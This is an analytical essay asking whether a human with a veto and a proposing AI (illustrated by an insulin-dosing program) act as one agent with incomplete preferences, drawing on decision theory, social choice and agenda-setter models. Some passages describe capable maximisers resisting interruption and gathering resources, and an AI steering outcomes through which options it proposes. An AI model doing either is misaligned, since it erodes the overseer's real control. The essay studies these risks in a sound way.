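# Human veto over AI proposals: is the pair a committee with incomplete preferences?

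## What is being asked when a human can refuse an AI's proposals?

Under a human veto, an AI recommends changes and a person decides whether each one happens. In 2021 and 2022, three hospitals in Shanghai used this arrangement in a trial of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. The program used each patient's data to recommend doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* that the physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Over five days, patients on these doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for patients whose doses senior physicians worked out themselves. The program did no worse than the senior physicians, by a margin the researchers had set in advance,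 but the results don't show that it did better.

The program could not put its own recommendations into effect, and the physicians mostly did not choose doses from scratch. They looked at the program's recommendations and let them through all but eight times. Each adopted dose had passed both the program's calculation and a physician's judgement, so the treatment was the joint work of the human and the AI, called "the pair" from here on. A physician on a real ward can also write in a different dose. In the simpler arrangement considered here, the AI proposes, the human accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves the status quo, meaning whatever state was already in place.

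The question is whether such a pair counts as one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that is capable of deliberation and action. That definition is too loose to settle much about a physician and a dosing program. Decision theorists also have a sharper test, which is whether an entity's choices fit together as if a single set of values lay behind them. Applying it requires no view about what goes on inside the entity. If the pair passes, an observer can predict its choices much as one predicts those of a person with known aims, by working out what would serve those aims best. If it fails, the observer needs some other method.

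### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. Utilities are numbers assigned to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 record the same ranking as 1, 2 and 500, and neither set measures how much better one option is than another.

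Gambles can be used to measure how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Suppose a physician ranks three ways a patient's next day might go: glucose in range is best, somewhat high is second, and dangerously low is worst. We give the best day a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask the physician what chance of the best day would make a gamble between those two exactly as good as a somewhat high day for certain. If the answer is 90%, the somewhat high day has a utility of 0.9.

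With these numbers the physician can compare doses whose results are uncertain. The expected utility of a dose is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A cautious dose with an 80% chance of an in-range day and a 20% chance of a somewhat high one has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. A stronger dose with a 95% chance of an in-range day and a 5% chance of a dangerous low has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The cautious dose has the higher expected utility, even though the stronger one is more likely to hit the target. An agent is an expected utility maximiser if all its choices fit one such set of utilities, whether or not it calculates them.

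Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, called axioms. The utilities of the outcomes are then fixed, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Transitivity, the most familiar of the four, means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means that the question put to the physician always has an answer, so for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. People sometimes object to continuity when the worst outcome is death, because they think no chance of dying is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

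Under independence, mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample in 1953. In one version there are 100 lottery tickets, and many people prefer an option in which every ticket pays $2,400 to one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the $2,400 prize is removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, but many people who make them don't think they have made a mistake.

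The remaining axiom, completeness, is the one that matters most for the pair. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone might prefer neither. If they valued the two exactly equally, adding a third new reader should make them prefer the first option, but they may well still have no preference. In that case they neither prefer one of the original options nor value them equally, which violates completeness.

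If an agent has even one pair of options like this, no utility function can represent its preferences. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an agent whose preferences fit a utility function has complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore cannot be an expected utility maximiser, however sensible it is otherwise.

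Many philosophers think it can be rational to have incomplete preferences, because rationality constrains the judgements a person holds and does not oblige anyone to hold a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add that it should at least be possible to fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules of rationality. Economists who equate preference with choice treat preferences as complete, because a person facing two options has to end up with one of them. Their approach has some appeal for a human-AI pair, which has no shared mind to consult, but it is much less obvious what preference the pair reveals when it leaves matters as they are.

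### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that breaking them costs money. A money pump is a series of offers that leaves whoever accepts them worse off by their own preferences. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example in 1955. It concerns a Mr. S., who has circular preferences among three academic posts (recounted in Levy, 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*).

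The philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells the story with a corrupt dean in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for C at a price of $20. The candidate prefers C, so the candidate pays, then pays another $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offer of C.

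The dean told no lies, and the candidate wanted every swap. The size of the fee hardly matters, because a candidate who prefers each new contract would pay something for it, perhaps only a cent. In this example, the candidate loses money because the preferences run in a circle. The same circle rules out a utility function, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

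That is a good argument against circular preferences, but not yet one against incomplete preferences. The dean profited from preferences the candidate had, whereas a candidate with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two contracts. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can be built against incomplete preferences too. How we should judge the human-AI pair depends in large part on whether those pumps work.

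### The coherence argument

People who think about advanced AI have drawn a much bigger conclusion from examples like the dean's. In its standard form the argument runs:

1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will, in some situations, give up something it values and get nothing in return.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not do that.
3. So sufficiently capable agents choose as expected utility maximisers.

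"Coherent" is the usual word for an agent that satisfies the axioms, hence the name.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to utility functions. It doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses, though it is sometimes credited with that claim. The claim has to be supported by money-pump arguments, one axiom at a time, and some philosophers deny that it holds for completeness.

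The claim about capable agents is an empirical conjecture. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) argues cautiously that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may, over time, favour agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Levine adds that developers train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning, which gives training an explicit objective by scoring the agents' actions with a numerical reward. But an agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing, and so isn't selected against, unless something like the dean offers it the right sequence of trades. Training a system on a score also doesn't guarantee that the finished system pursues that score, as Levine notes. And exact maximisation takes more computation than any real agent has, so at best the argument predicts something that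 resembles a maximiser.

Suppose, though, that the argument is roughly right. It doesn't require the agent to have one body or one brain. A firm can lose money on a cycle of trades, and so can a physician working with a dosing program. If the pair is capable, and capable agents do not throw away what they value, then the pair's choices ought to fit a single utility function, whatever the two members are like separately.

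### Why it matters for oracles and approval steps

This would be awkward, because one reason for putting a human in the middle is to avoid building a powerful agent at all. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions and takes no other action. The contrast is with an AI agent, which might also send emails or operate machinery. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, argued for stopping at oracles on the grounds that a rule allowing an AI to do nothing except put pixels on a screen is simple, and that outside auditors might be able to check it. Rules about how much an agent may do would be blurrier and harder to enforce. (In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The hope it expresses is common enough.)

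The same post illustrates the difficulty. Byrnes suggested that if an oracle turns out to be too weak, people could ask it how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves. The oracle would have done nothing except answer questions, but it and its users would together have built a more powerful AI, and its answers would have influenced which one they built.

Approval steps rest on a similar hope, and people are designing them now. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for medical AI. At the middle level, "human-confirmed execution", the system prepares an order ready for release, but a clinician must first give explicit and informed authorisation for that case. One level up, the system may act without this authorisation. They regard the higher levels as optional and think some uses may properly stay at the middle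 level or below. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, and a physician reviews the draft before any advice reaches the patient.

Outside medicine, the coding tool Claude Code can show its user a plan before starting work, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of these plans. So people can use a veto much more often than they did on the Shanghai wards.

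If the coherence argument applies to pairs, then under each of these designs the pair would be a maximiser, even if the AI by itself only suggests options. The pair would behave as one agent with one utility function, which need not be the human's, because the AI influences which options come up. Writers on AI risk worry that a capable maximiser with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and prevent interruptions, since both make the goal easier to reach. The same reasoning would then apply to the pair.

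This would not make every such pair dangerous. A level-headed physician working alone might satisfy all four axioms without worrying anyone. A pair that escapes the argument is not necessarily safe either, because a muddled committee can do plenty of harm. The narrower question is whether a veto changes what kind of thing is choosing or only what it aims at.

A human's veto may change what kind of agent the human and AI form together. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that a committee that changes course only by unanimous agreement can have incomplete preferences, meaning that it keeps whichever of two states it already has when its members disagree. Such a committee would fit no single utility function, but it still could not be exploited. A human with a veto and an AI that makes the proposals look much like a committee of two.

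## How does a veto give the pair incomplete preferences?

Suppose a physician and a dosing program look after one patient, and four regimens are possible. Q is the patient's present regimen, the status quo. A is a strict new regimen that keeps glucose in range for more of the day. A-minus is A with every dose half an hour late, which makes it slightly worse for everyone. B is a looser regimen, which the physician likes best because the patient will find it easier to keep up.

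| Regimen | Human's utility | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Q (status quo) | 0 | 0 |
| A-minus | 1 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are made up. The AI's score is whatever quantity determines which regimens the program recommends, and it may simply be predicted time in range. Saying the program "prefers" A to B means only that A has the higher score. For now, only the order within each column matters, and a 3 for the physician isn't comparable to a 3 for the program.

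The patient moves to a new regimen only if the program recommends it and the physician accepts. Suppose both follow a myopic veto rule, under which each compares the new regimen with the present one and ignores what might come up later. Then the pair's ranking is the unanimity relation, in which one regimen beats another only if both members prefer it.

The pair prefers A to A-minus because A is higher in both columns. It prefers A, A-minus and B to Q for the same reason. But the physician prefers B to A (3 to 2), while the program scores A higher (4 to 2). They also disagree about B and A-minus, since the physician prefers B (3 to 1) and the program scores A-minus higher (3 to 2). The pair therefore has a preference in only four of the six possible comparisons among the four regimens.

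The pair's preferences are incomplete but consistent. If both members prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then both prefer X to Z, so the unanimity relation is transitive and has no cycles.

### No single utility function fits

Suppose we give each regimen one number that represents the pair's preferences. If A's number were higher than B's, the pair would swap B for A, but the physician refuses that swap. If B's number were higher, the pair would swap A for B, but the program never recommends it. So A and B must have the same number. By the same reasoning, A-minus and B must have the same number, which means A and A-minus do too. But the pair prefers A to A-minus, so no assignment of numbers can represent its preferences.

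Adding the two columns gives totals of 6 for A, 5 for B, 4 for A-minus and 0 for Q. These totals agree with all four preferences the pair has, but they also put A above B, so an observer relying on them would expect a swap from B to A that never happens.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth calls numbers like these a "weak utility" function. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number, but an option can have a higher number without being preferred. Economists have an older name for this, a Richter-Peleg utility, and Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) define it in much the same way in *Partial representations of orderings*. One always exists if there are finitely many options and the preferences have no cycles. You can construct one by placing each option after all those it is preferred to, then numbering the options in order.

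The trouble is that there may be several such lines. Here there are three, because B can go anywhere above Q:

- Q, A-minus, A, B
- Q, A-minus, B, A
- Q, B, A-minus, A

The first line is the physician's ranking, the last is the program's, and the middle one comes from adding the columns. Choosing one of these lines means assuming that the pair has a preference between A and B that we haven't discovered yet. Wentworth objects to this assumption, and in the example it is plainly false, because we can see both columns and they disagree.

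### A gap is not a tie

The pair has a preference gap between A and B, meaning that it prefers neither and still would if one of them were slightly improved, as in the choice between more readers and longer lives. Unlike an indifferent pair, it doesn't swap A-minus and B back and forth when swapping has no downside, and it doesn't prefer the slightly better A to B.

A large enough improvement to A would make the pair prefer it to B. The improved version would need the physician to value it at more than 3 and would still need a score above 2. So the pair isn't refusing on principle to compare the two regimens, and how much improvement is needed depends on how much the members disagree.

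Eisermann (2018) points out in *Arrovian juntas* that ties also carry over from one comparison to the next, while gaps don't. If X ties with Y and Y with Z, then X ties with Z. But B has a gap with both A and A-minus, even though A and A-minus are clearly ranked against each other.

The pair won't switch the patient from A to B or from B to A. By construction, its preferences are incomplete but don't change, since neither column of the table changes when the regimen does. Someone who hadn't seen the table might instead think that the pair's preferences change to favour whichever regimen the patient is on. Economists have noticed the same habit in individual people, and Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, compares these two explanations of it. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what the person owns, in effect treating one person with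 different belongings as several agents. Mandler objects that many claims about preferences then become impossible to test, and that nobody can judge whether a decision makes the person better off.

On this view, keeping the status quo need not be irrational. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, went further and built a theory of rational choice that allows for a pull towards the status quo. The standard theory is a special case of it. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, suggests that people have gaps in their preferences when their options offer different kinds of benefit rather than different amounts of the same one, so that they are "of several minds" about the trade-off. In the pair, the differing views belong to two separate parties, the human and the AI.

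When the pair has a gap between two options, it keeps the one it has because the procedure requires two approvals for any change, and one is always missing. A gap alone wouldn't have this effect. A person with a gap between two holidays might toss a coin, or switch for no reason.

### The order of offers matters

Suppose the patient starts on Q again, but A-minus comes up first and B second. Both members gain from moving to A-minus, so the program recommends it and the physician accepts. When B comes up, the physician prefers it, but the program's score would fall from 3 to 2, so the program doesn't recommend it and the patient stays on A-minus.

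If the order is reversed, B comes up first, both members gain, and the patient moves to B. The program then recommends A-minus, which would raise its score from 2 to 3. The physician refuses because the physician's score would fall from 3 to 1, so the patient stays on B.

This is path dependence, which means the final state depends on the order in which the options came up. The regimens, the members and their rankings were the same both times. A program that could choose the order of its recommendations would therefore have some power over the result, even though the physician could refuse every one.

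Whatever the order, though, the pair never finishes a list with an option that another option on the list beats. If A comes up as well, there are six possible orders. The patient ends on B in the two orders that start with B and on A in the other four, but never on A-minus. Suppose that X was on the list and beats the final state. Every change the pair made was an improvement for both members, so both like the final state at least as much as whatever they had when X came up. X would have beaten that too, and the pair would have taken it. After that, the pair could only have moved to something both members like more than X, so X can't beat the final state.

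*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a person who goes down a list in this way, comparing each option with the current one and keeping the current one when the two are incomparable. Mu works out exactly which patterns of choice this procedure can produce, so observed choices could contradict the model.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow founded the modern theory of how groups combine their members' rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, he came to defend transitive group preferences because they make a group's choices independent of the path taken. Charles Plott later made this idea precise. Suppose a group divides the options into batches, chooses from each batch, then chooses again among the winners. Its choice is path independent if the final result is the same however the options are divided.

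The pair passes Plott's test if it can keep more than one winner. However we divide A, A-minus and B into batches, the pair is left with a shortlist of A and B. So the ranking alone doesn't cause the path dependence. The order matters because a patient can only be on one regimen at a time, and each regimen becomes the status quo for the next decision. A clinic could remove some of the effect by collecting the recommendations and drawing up the shortlist before changing anything, but it would still have to choose between A and B.

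### Hidden state

In the example, each member's ranking stays the same whatever happened before, but sometimes preferences seem to depend on history. *Why Subagents?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If the only states are the two cities, these preferences contradict each other.

Wentworth solves this by adding hidden state, internal variables that affect later choices but aren't visible from outside. We split "New York" into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", and do the same wherever later preferences depend on how the traveller arrived. Preferences over these fuller states no longer depend on the path. The traveller can't move directly from one version of New York to the other, which leaves a gap in the preferences between them.

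Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Two histories can end with the same prices but different people rich, and the market as a whole will then hold different assets. The traders would never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, because the losers would object. So the market stays with its existing distribution, much as the pair stays with A or B.

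A clinic has hidden state too. Once the nurses have learned the routine for regimen B, going back to Q differs from having stayed on it, even if the prescription is identical. An observer who recorded only prescriptions might see the physician prefer B to Q in March and Q to B in June, and conclude that the pair was incoherent.

Taken too far, this way of rescuing consistency makes any behaviour consistent, because no cycle can appear if we count every visit to a state as a new state. Mandler's complaint about preferences that change with ownership also applies here. To say anything testable about the pair, we would have to decide in advance which internal variables count.

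### When there is no status quo to keep

Suppose the manufacturer withdraws the insulin used in regimen Q and the patient must start on something else today. The unanimity relation rules out A-minus, because A is available and ranks above it, but it doesn't rank A against B. The rule "keep what you have" can't settle the choice either, because the patient no longer has a regimen to keep.

The pair will end up with one of them, but something outside the ranking has to settle which. The clinic might let the physician choose from the shortlist, start the patient on the program's top recommendation, or toss a coin. The first method gives the patient B and the second gives A, so a seemingly minor rule for emergencies decides the dispute. The same problem can arise without an emergency. If the patient is still on Q and the program offers the physician A and B together, both members prefer either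 treatment to Q, so the myopic veto rule allows either.

It can also be unclear what the status quo is. Suppose the physician approves A-minus at eight, the first dose is due at noon, and B comes up at ten. If the status quo is still Q, both members prefer B to it, and B goes through. If the status quo is already A-minus, the program holds B back. The same two rankings lead to different treatments, depending on how the hospital's software defines "current".

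### From a ranking back to a committee

So far we have worked out the pair's ranking from its two members. Wentworth also claims the converse, that any ranking without cycles over finitely many states can be represented by a committee that needs unanimous agreement.

To build the committee, we use every line from earlier that respects the existing preferences as the ranking of one imaginary member. If X beats Y, then X is higher on every line, so all the members prefer X. If X and Y have a gap, X is higher on some line and Y is higher on another, so at least one member objects to a change in either direction. The committee therefore accepts a change exactly when the existing preferences favor it.

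A much smaller committee is usually enough. The smallest number of members that reproduces a ranking is its order dimension, an idea Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The name comes from picturing each member's utility as one axis of a graph, so that one option beats another when it lies further along every axis. The running example has order dimension two. The first and last lines, which are the physician's ranking and the program's, are enough to reproduce it.

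Economists call this a multi-utility representation, a set of utility functions such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function gives X at least as high a number. Bosi and colleagues note that every transitive ranking has one, whether or not it is complete. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) found that surprisingly weak conditions guarantee one even if the functions must be continuous, but not if the set must be finite. These results are about outcomes that are certain, and gambles need further conditions.

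Wentworth counts one option as preferred to another if a chain of preferences leads to it, which makes the ranking transitive automatically. A real pair's preferences might not be transitive. For example, a physician might accept a change from Q to A-minus, and from A-minus to A, but refuse to go straight from Q to A because the change is too large. These preferences have no cycle, but no unanimous committee with fixed rankings would have them, because any member who prefers A to A-minus and A-minus to Q also prefers A to Q.

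Two members are not always enough. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives a ranking of six options that needs three. Suppose the options are three drugs, a, b and c, and the three two-drug combinations ab, ac and bc. Each combination beats the two drugs in it, and every other comparison is a gap. Since a has a gap with bc, some member must put a above bc, and so above b and c. Likewise, some member must put b above ac, and so above a. These must be different members, because nobody can put a above b and b above a. Drug c needs a third member for the same reason. Candeal also extends the pattern to infinitely many options, where no finite committee is large enough.

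So the two-member model can be tested. A physician and a program with one fixed ranking each can never produce the pattern of the three drugs. If their decisions did show it, either somebody else had a veto or at least one of the two didn't have a single complete ranking. The second is quite likely with a human, who may have gaps in their preferences.

Some readers of Wentworth's essay objected that we can't learn anything about what is inside a system from a representation like this. If we can describe every acyclic ranking as a committee, then being able to do so is no evidence that there is a committee. People who think the human mind consists of competing parts usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps.

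Wentworth replied that most conceivable patterns of behaviour contain cycles, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Wentworth also conjectured that evolution favours systems actually built from members with vetoes, because a random change to such a system produces another committee, which still avoids cycles, while a random change to some other design will probably introduce one. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, which was about mechanism rather than behaviour. The second would answer it, but only if the conjecture is true.

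This barely affects the model of the physician and the program, because we knew about both members before we wrote down any ranking. It does matter to anyone trying to infer the members from the pair's decisions alone. An observer could recover the first and last lines of the example, but couldn't tell which was the physician's. The observer also couldn't tell whether a third member, with the middle line as a ranking, had a vote too, since that member would never be the only one to object. Aryal (2025) generalizes this point in *Coordinate-free utility theory*. A ranking determines only the whole family of utility functions compatible with it, and with finitely many options, X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the family assigns X at least as much utility as Y.

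### Who can hold the veto?

A shared veto is one way to combine two rankings. It would be nice to have a fairer or more decisive one, some rule that gives a little weight to each member and always reaches a verdict. Arrow's famous theorem is that, under mild conditions, the only rule that always produces a complete and transitive group ranking is dictatorship by one member. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, asked what happens if the group's ranking is allowed to have gaps. The conditions are these:

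- There are at least three options and finitely many members, each with a complete and transitive ranking.
- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of the members' rankings.
- If every member strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks X and Y depends only on how the members rank X and Y, and not on any third option.
- The group's ranking is transitive, but it may be incomplete.

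Weymark proved that any such rule gives power to exactly one set of members, called an oligarchy, which has a single member if the rule is a dictatorship. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer X to Y, the group does too. If one oligarch strictly prefers X to Y and another strictly prefers Y to X, the group has a gap between the two options.

Allan Gibbard had proved a similar theorem in 1969. Gibbard kept the group's ranking complete but required only strict preference to be transitive, so ties did not have to carry over. Disagreement among the oligarchs then produces a tie instead of a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard called these arrangements "liberum veto oligarchies". The name comes from the rule that let a single deputy block the old Polish parliament. In the running example, A would tie with B and B would tie with A-minus, but A would still beat A-minus,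 which is the pattern of ties that no utility function could fit.

We can follow the main step of Weymark's proof with the physician and the program. Suppose the pair ranked B at least as high as A, as the physician does. Both members prefer A to A-minus, so the pair does too, and by transitivity it must prefer B to A-minus. But the program scores A-minus above B, so the physician has overruled it on that comparison. Weymark shows that, under these conditions, a member who can overrule everyone else on one comparison can do so on all of them, which makes the physician a dictator. Now suppose the pair ranked A at least as high as B, and add a fifth regimen that the physician puts between B and A and the program puts below B. By the same steps, the program is a dictator. If neither member is a dictator, the pair's preferences must therefore have a gap between A and B.

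With two members, only three arrangements are possible:

- The human dictates, and the pair's ranking from the top is B, A, A-minus, Q. A ward where the physician can write in any dose, whatever the program recommends, is close to this.
- The AI dictates, and the ranking is A, A-minus, B, Q. This is what happens if the physician signs everything.
- Both hold a veto, and the pair has the unanimity relation with its two gaps.

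It is hard to tell from the number of refusals whether people sign everything regardless or happen to agree with the program. The Shanghai physicians adopted almost every recommendation, which we would expect in either case. A dictator in Arrow's sense prevails when the others disagree, so only the disagreements are informative.

Weymark's theorem applies to rules that use only the order in which each member ranks the options. Adding the two columns would give a complete ranking without a dictator, but it uses the sizes of the numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. A pair that could measure how strongly each member cared, or pay one of them to give way, would not be bound by the result. The requirement to handle every combination of rankings is also strong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether it is reasonable depends on the choice at hand. If developers train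 a program to predict the physician's own judgement, the two may disagree only in limited ways, and a rule that had to handle only those disagreements might do better.

When members can be indifferent, more than one rule is possible. Eisermann classified all the possible rules, including hierarchies that affect the outcome only when somebody is indifferent. In one of them, the physician decides everything and the program only breaks the physician's ties. Weymark shows that only one rule is left if we also require it to treat the members alike and to count a change that benefits someone and harms nobody as an improvement. Under that rule, every member has a veto, but a member who is indifferent doesn't use it. Wentworth's committee works this way, whereas under the stricter myopic veto rule an indifferent physician refuses.

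Weymark also notes a trade-off between sharing power and being able to rank options. The pair would have a preference in all six comparisons among the four regimens if either member decided alone, but it has one in only four when both hold a veto. If a pharmacist also had to approve every change, the group might lose some of those four preferences but could never gain a new one.

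## What does the AI decide if the human can always refuse?

The committee model gives the dosing program its own ranking, but an oracle might not have one. If the oracle isn't trying to bring anything about, perhaps the human is the only member of the committee and the AI is more like a reference book.

People argued about this after Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to estimate how likely an answer is to be true, and would not reward it for achieving anything in the world. Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up research, and they suggest also using it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated risk of harm is too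 high. Such a guardrail would be like a committee member who can veto proposals but not make them.

### Does following advice turn the adviser into an agent?

One commenter on an online summary of the paper wrote that if you act on the system's advice in any way, "then it's an agent". Another replied that this depends on how developers train a system, not on how people use it, and that nobody was proposing to train this one on the results of the experiments it suggested. A third compared the case to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Perhaps the whole room understands Chinese even though the person doesn't, and in the same way the model together with how people use it might be an agent even if the model alone isn't.

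The best argument in the exchange came from a defender of the proposal. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs bring about a certain result even when people try to prevent it, so those outputs must depend on how people will respond. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, which stays the same whatever anyone plans to do with the answers.

We can test this on the ward. Suppose the physicians start giving half of every dose the program recommends. If the program chooses its recommendations to reach a certain glucose level, and accounts for the halving, it will double them. An oracle that answers the question "what dose, if given in full, would keep this patient in range?" will give the same answer as before.

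The defender set aside self-fulfilling predictions as an exception. An election forecast, for example, can affect how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else.

Critics were more worried about the obvious ways of using an oracle, such as asking it what code to put in a robot and then putting that code in the robot. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer is a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could turn their system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, then feeding in the observations that follow each action. They discuss this as a form of misuse. But the Shanghai wards ran much the same loop for good medical reasons.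 The AI took in new glucose readings and proposed new doses, and physicians gave nearly all of them.

### Forecasts and plans

To model the pair, we need to know what determines which options reach the human, but we don't have to decide whether the AI is an agent.

Suppose the physician asks an oracle what would happen under each of the regimens A, A-minus and B. For each one, the oracle forecasts the time in range and how likely the patient is to stick to it. The physician reads all three forecasts and chooses B. The forecasts may have changed the physician's mind, but only the physician's preferences determine the choice, so the pair's ranking is the physician's ranking.

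Now suppose the physician asks which regimen would keep glucose in range for longest. The true answer is A, so the physician hears only about A. The oracle has no goals and chose this answer because it was true. But the physician's question made time in range the AI's score, and that score acts as a second member of the committee because it determined which regimen the physician could consider.

I think this settles most of the dispute. Answering truthfully doesn't make a system an agent, as the defender says, but the critics are right that a truthful answer can still advance an aim. One critic noted that an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as we label its outputs "moves". Much depends on how those classifications are used. A person who sees a rating for every legal move can still play the one they find most interesting. If the software passes on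 only the top-rated move, it has already made the choice, and the person can only object.

Using oracles only for forecasts is therefore appealing, but it's impractical when there are many options. If a patient has four injections a day and each can be any of 20 doses, there are 160,000 possible regimens, and no physician will read that many forecasts. If the physician shortens the list, they will miss every good regimen they didn't think of. If the program shortens it, it has to score the regimens to decide which to keep.

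A critic in the same thread noted that several world models could fit all the data, each with its own consistent answers to our questions, and that a superintelligent system might be able to choose between them without anyone noticing. The defender replied that training a system on a company's share price, over years of actions and observations, almost guarantees a powerful agent, whereas scoring a system directly on its answers is much less likely to produce one. The critic agreed that there is a spectrum, but thought people could easily build an agent by accident. Their disagreement is about hidden aims, but an AI can become a second member of the committee without any, when the human asks it an ordinary question about the best way to do something.

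### What proposing is worth

Suppose the program scores the options and makes the proposals. The patient is on Q. The program recommends A, which has the highest score, and the physician accepts because A is worth 2 to the physician and Q is worth 0. B is worth 3 to the physician, but the program never recommends it because it scores lower than A.

When the order of offers came from outside, the patient could end up on either A or B. Now the program picks the offers, and the result follows a simple rule. The pair gets the option with the highest AI's score among those the human prefers to the status quo:

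maximise s(x) subject to h(x) > h(q)

Here s is the AI's score, h is the human's utility and q is the status quo. If no acceptable option has a higher score than q, nothing changes.

So the human decides which options are acceptable and the AI decides everything else. If A were unavailable, the program would recommend A-minus, with a score of 3, and the physician would end up with a regimen worth 1 to them even though one worth 3 was available. If the physician made the proposals and the program held only a veto, the patient would go straight to B. Both members have a veto in either arrangement and the unanimity relation is the same, so the outcomes differ only because of who proposes.

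Making several proposals in a row wouldn't let the program reach a regimen it couldn't reach with one, as long as it has full information about the physician's preferences and the physician follows the myopic veto rule. Each accepted proposal is an improvement for the physician, so the last regimen is better for them than Q, and the program could have recommended it at the start.

### Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter

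*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation with an agenda setter, such as a school board or government agency, that proposes a budget voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback budget, often last year's or nothing at all. In the main model, the setter wants the largest budget that will pass, but Romer and Rosenthal also consider a setter with a favourite level of spending, which is closer to our case.

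Suppose the options are points on a line. The human's ideal is 0, and they prefer points closer to it. The AI's score is highest at 8 and falls with distance from 8. The human therefore accepts any proposal closer to 0 than the status quo is, and the AI proposes whichever of those points is closest to 8.

| Status quo | Human accepts anything between | Result | Human's distance from 0 | AI's distance from 8 |
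|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 and 10 | 8 | 10 → 8 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | −3 and 3 | 3 (no change) | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| −2 | −2 and 2 | just under 2 | 2 → just under 2 | 10 → about 6 |
| −6 | −6 and 6 | just under 6 | 6 → just under 6 | 14 → about 2 |

From a status quo of 10, the AI gets exactly its ideal, and the human gains a little. From −6, the AI moves the result past the human's ideal to a point on the other side that is barely better for the human than −6. A human who could make the proposals would go from −6 straight to 0, because the AI's score is higher there too.

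A veto protects the human when the status quo is between the two ideals. If the human's ideal is 0, the AI's is 8 and the status quo is 3, any move towards 8 is worse for the human and any move towards 0 is worse for the AI, so the status quo stays whoever proposes.

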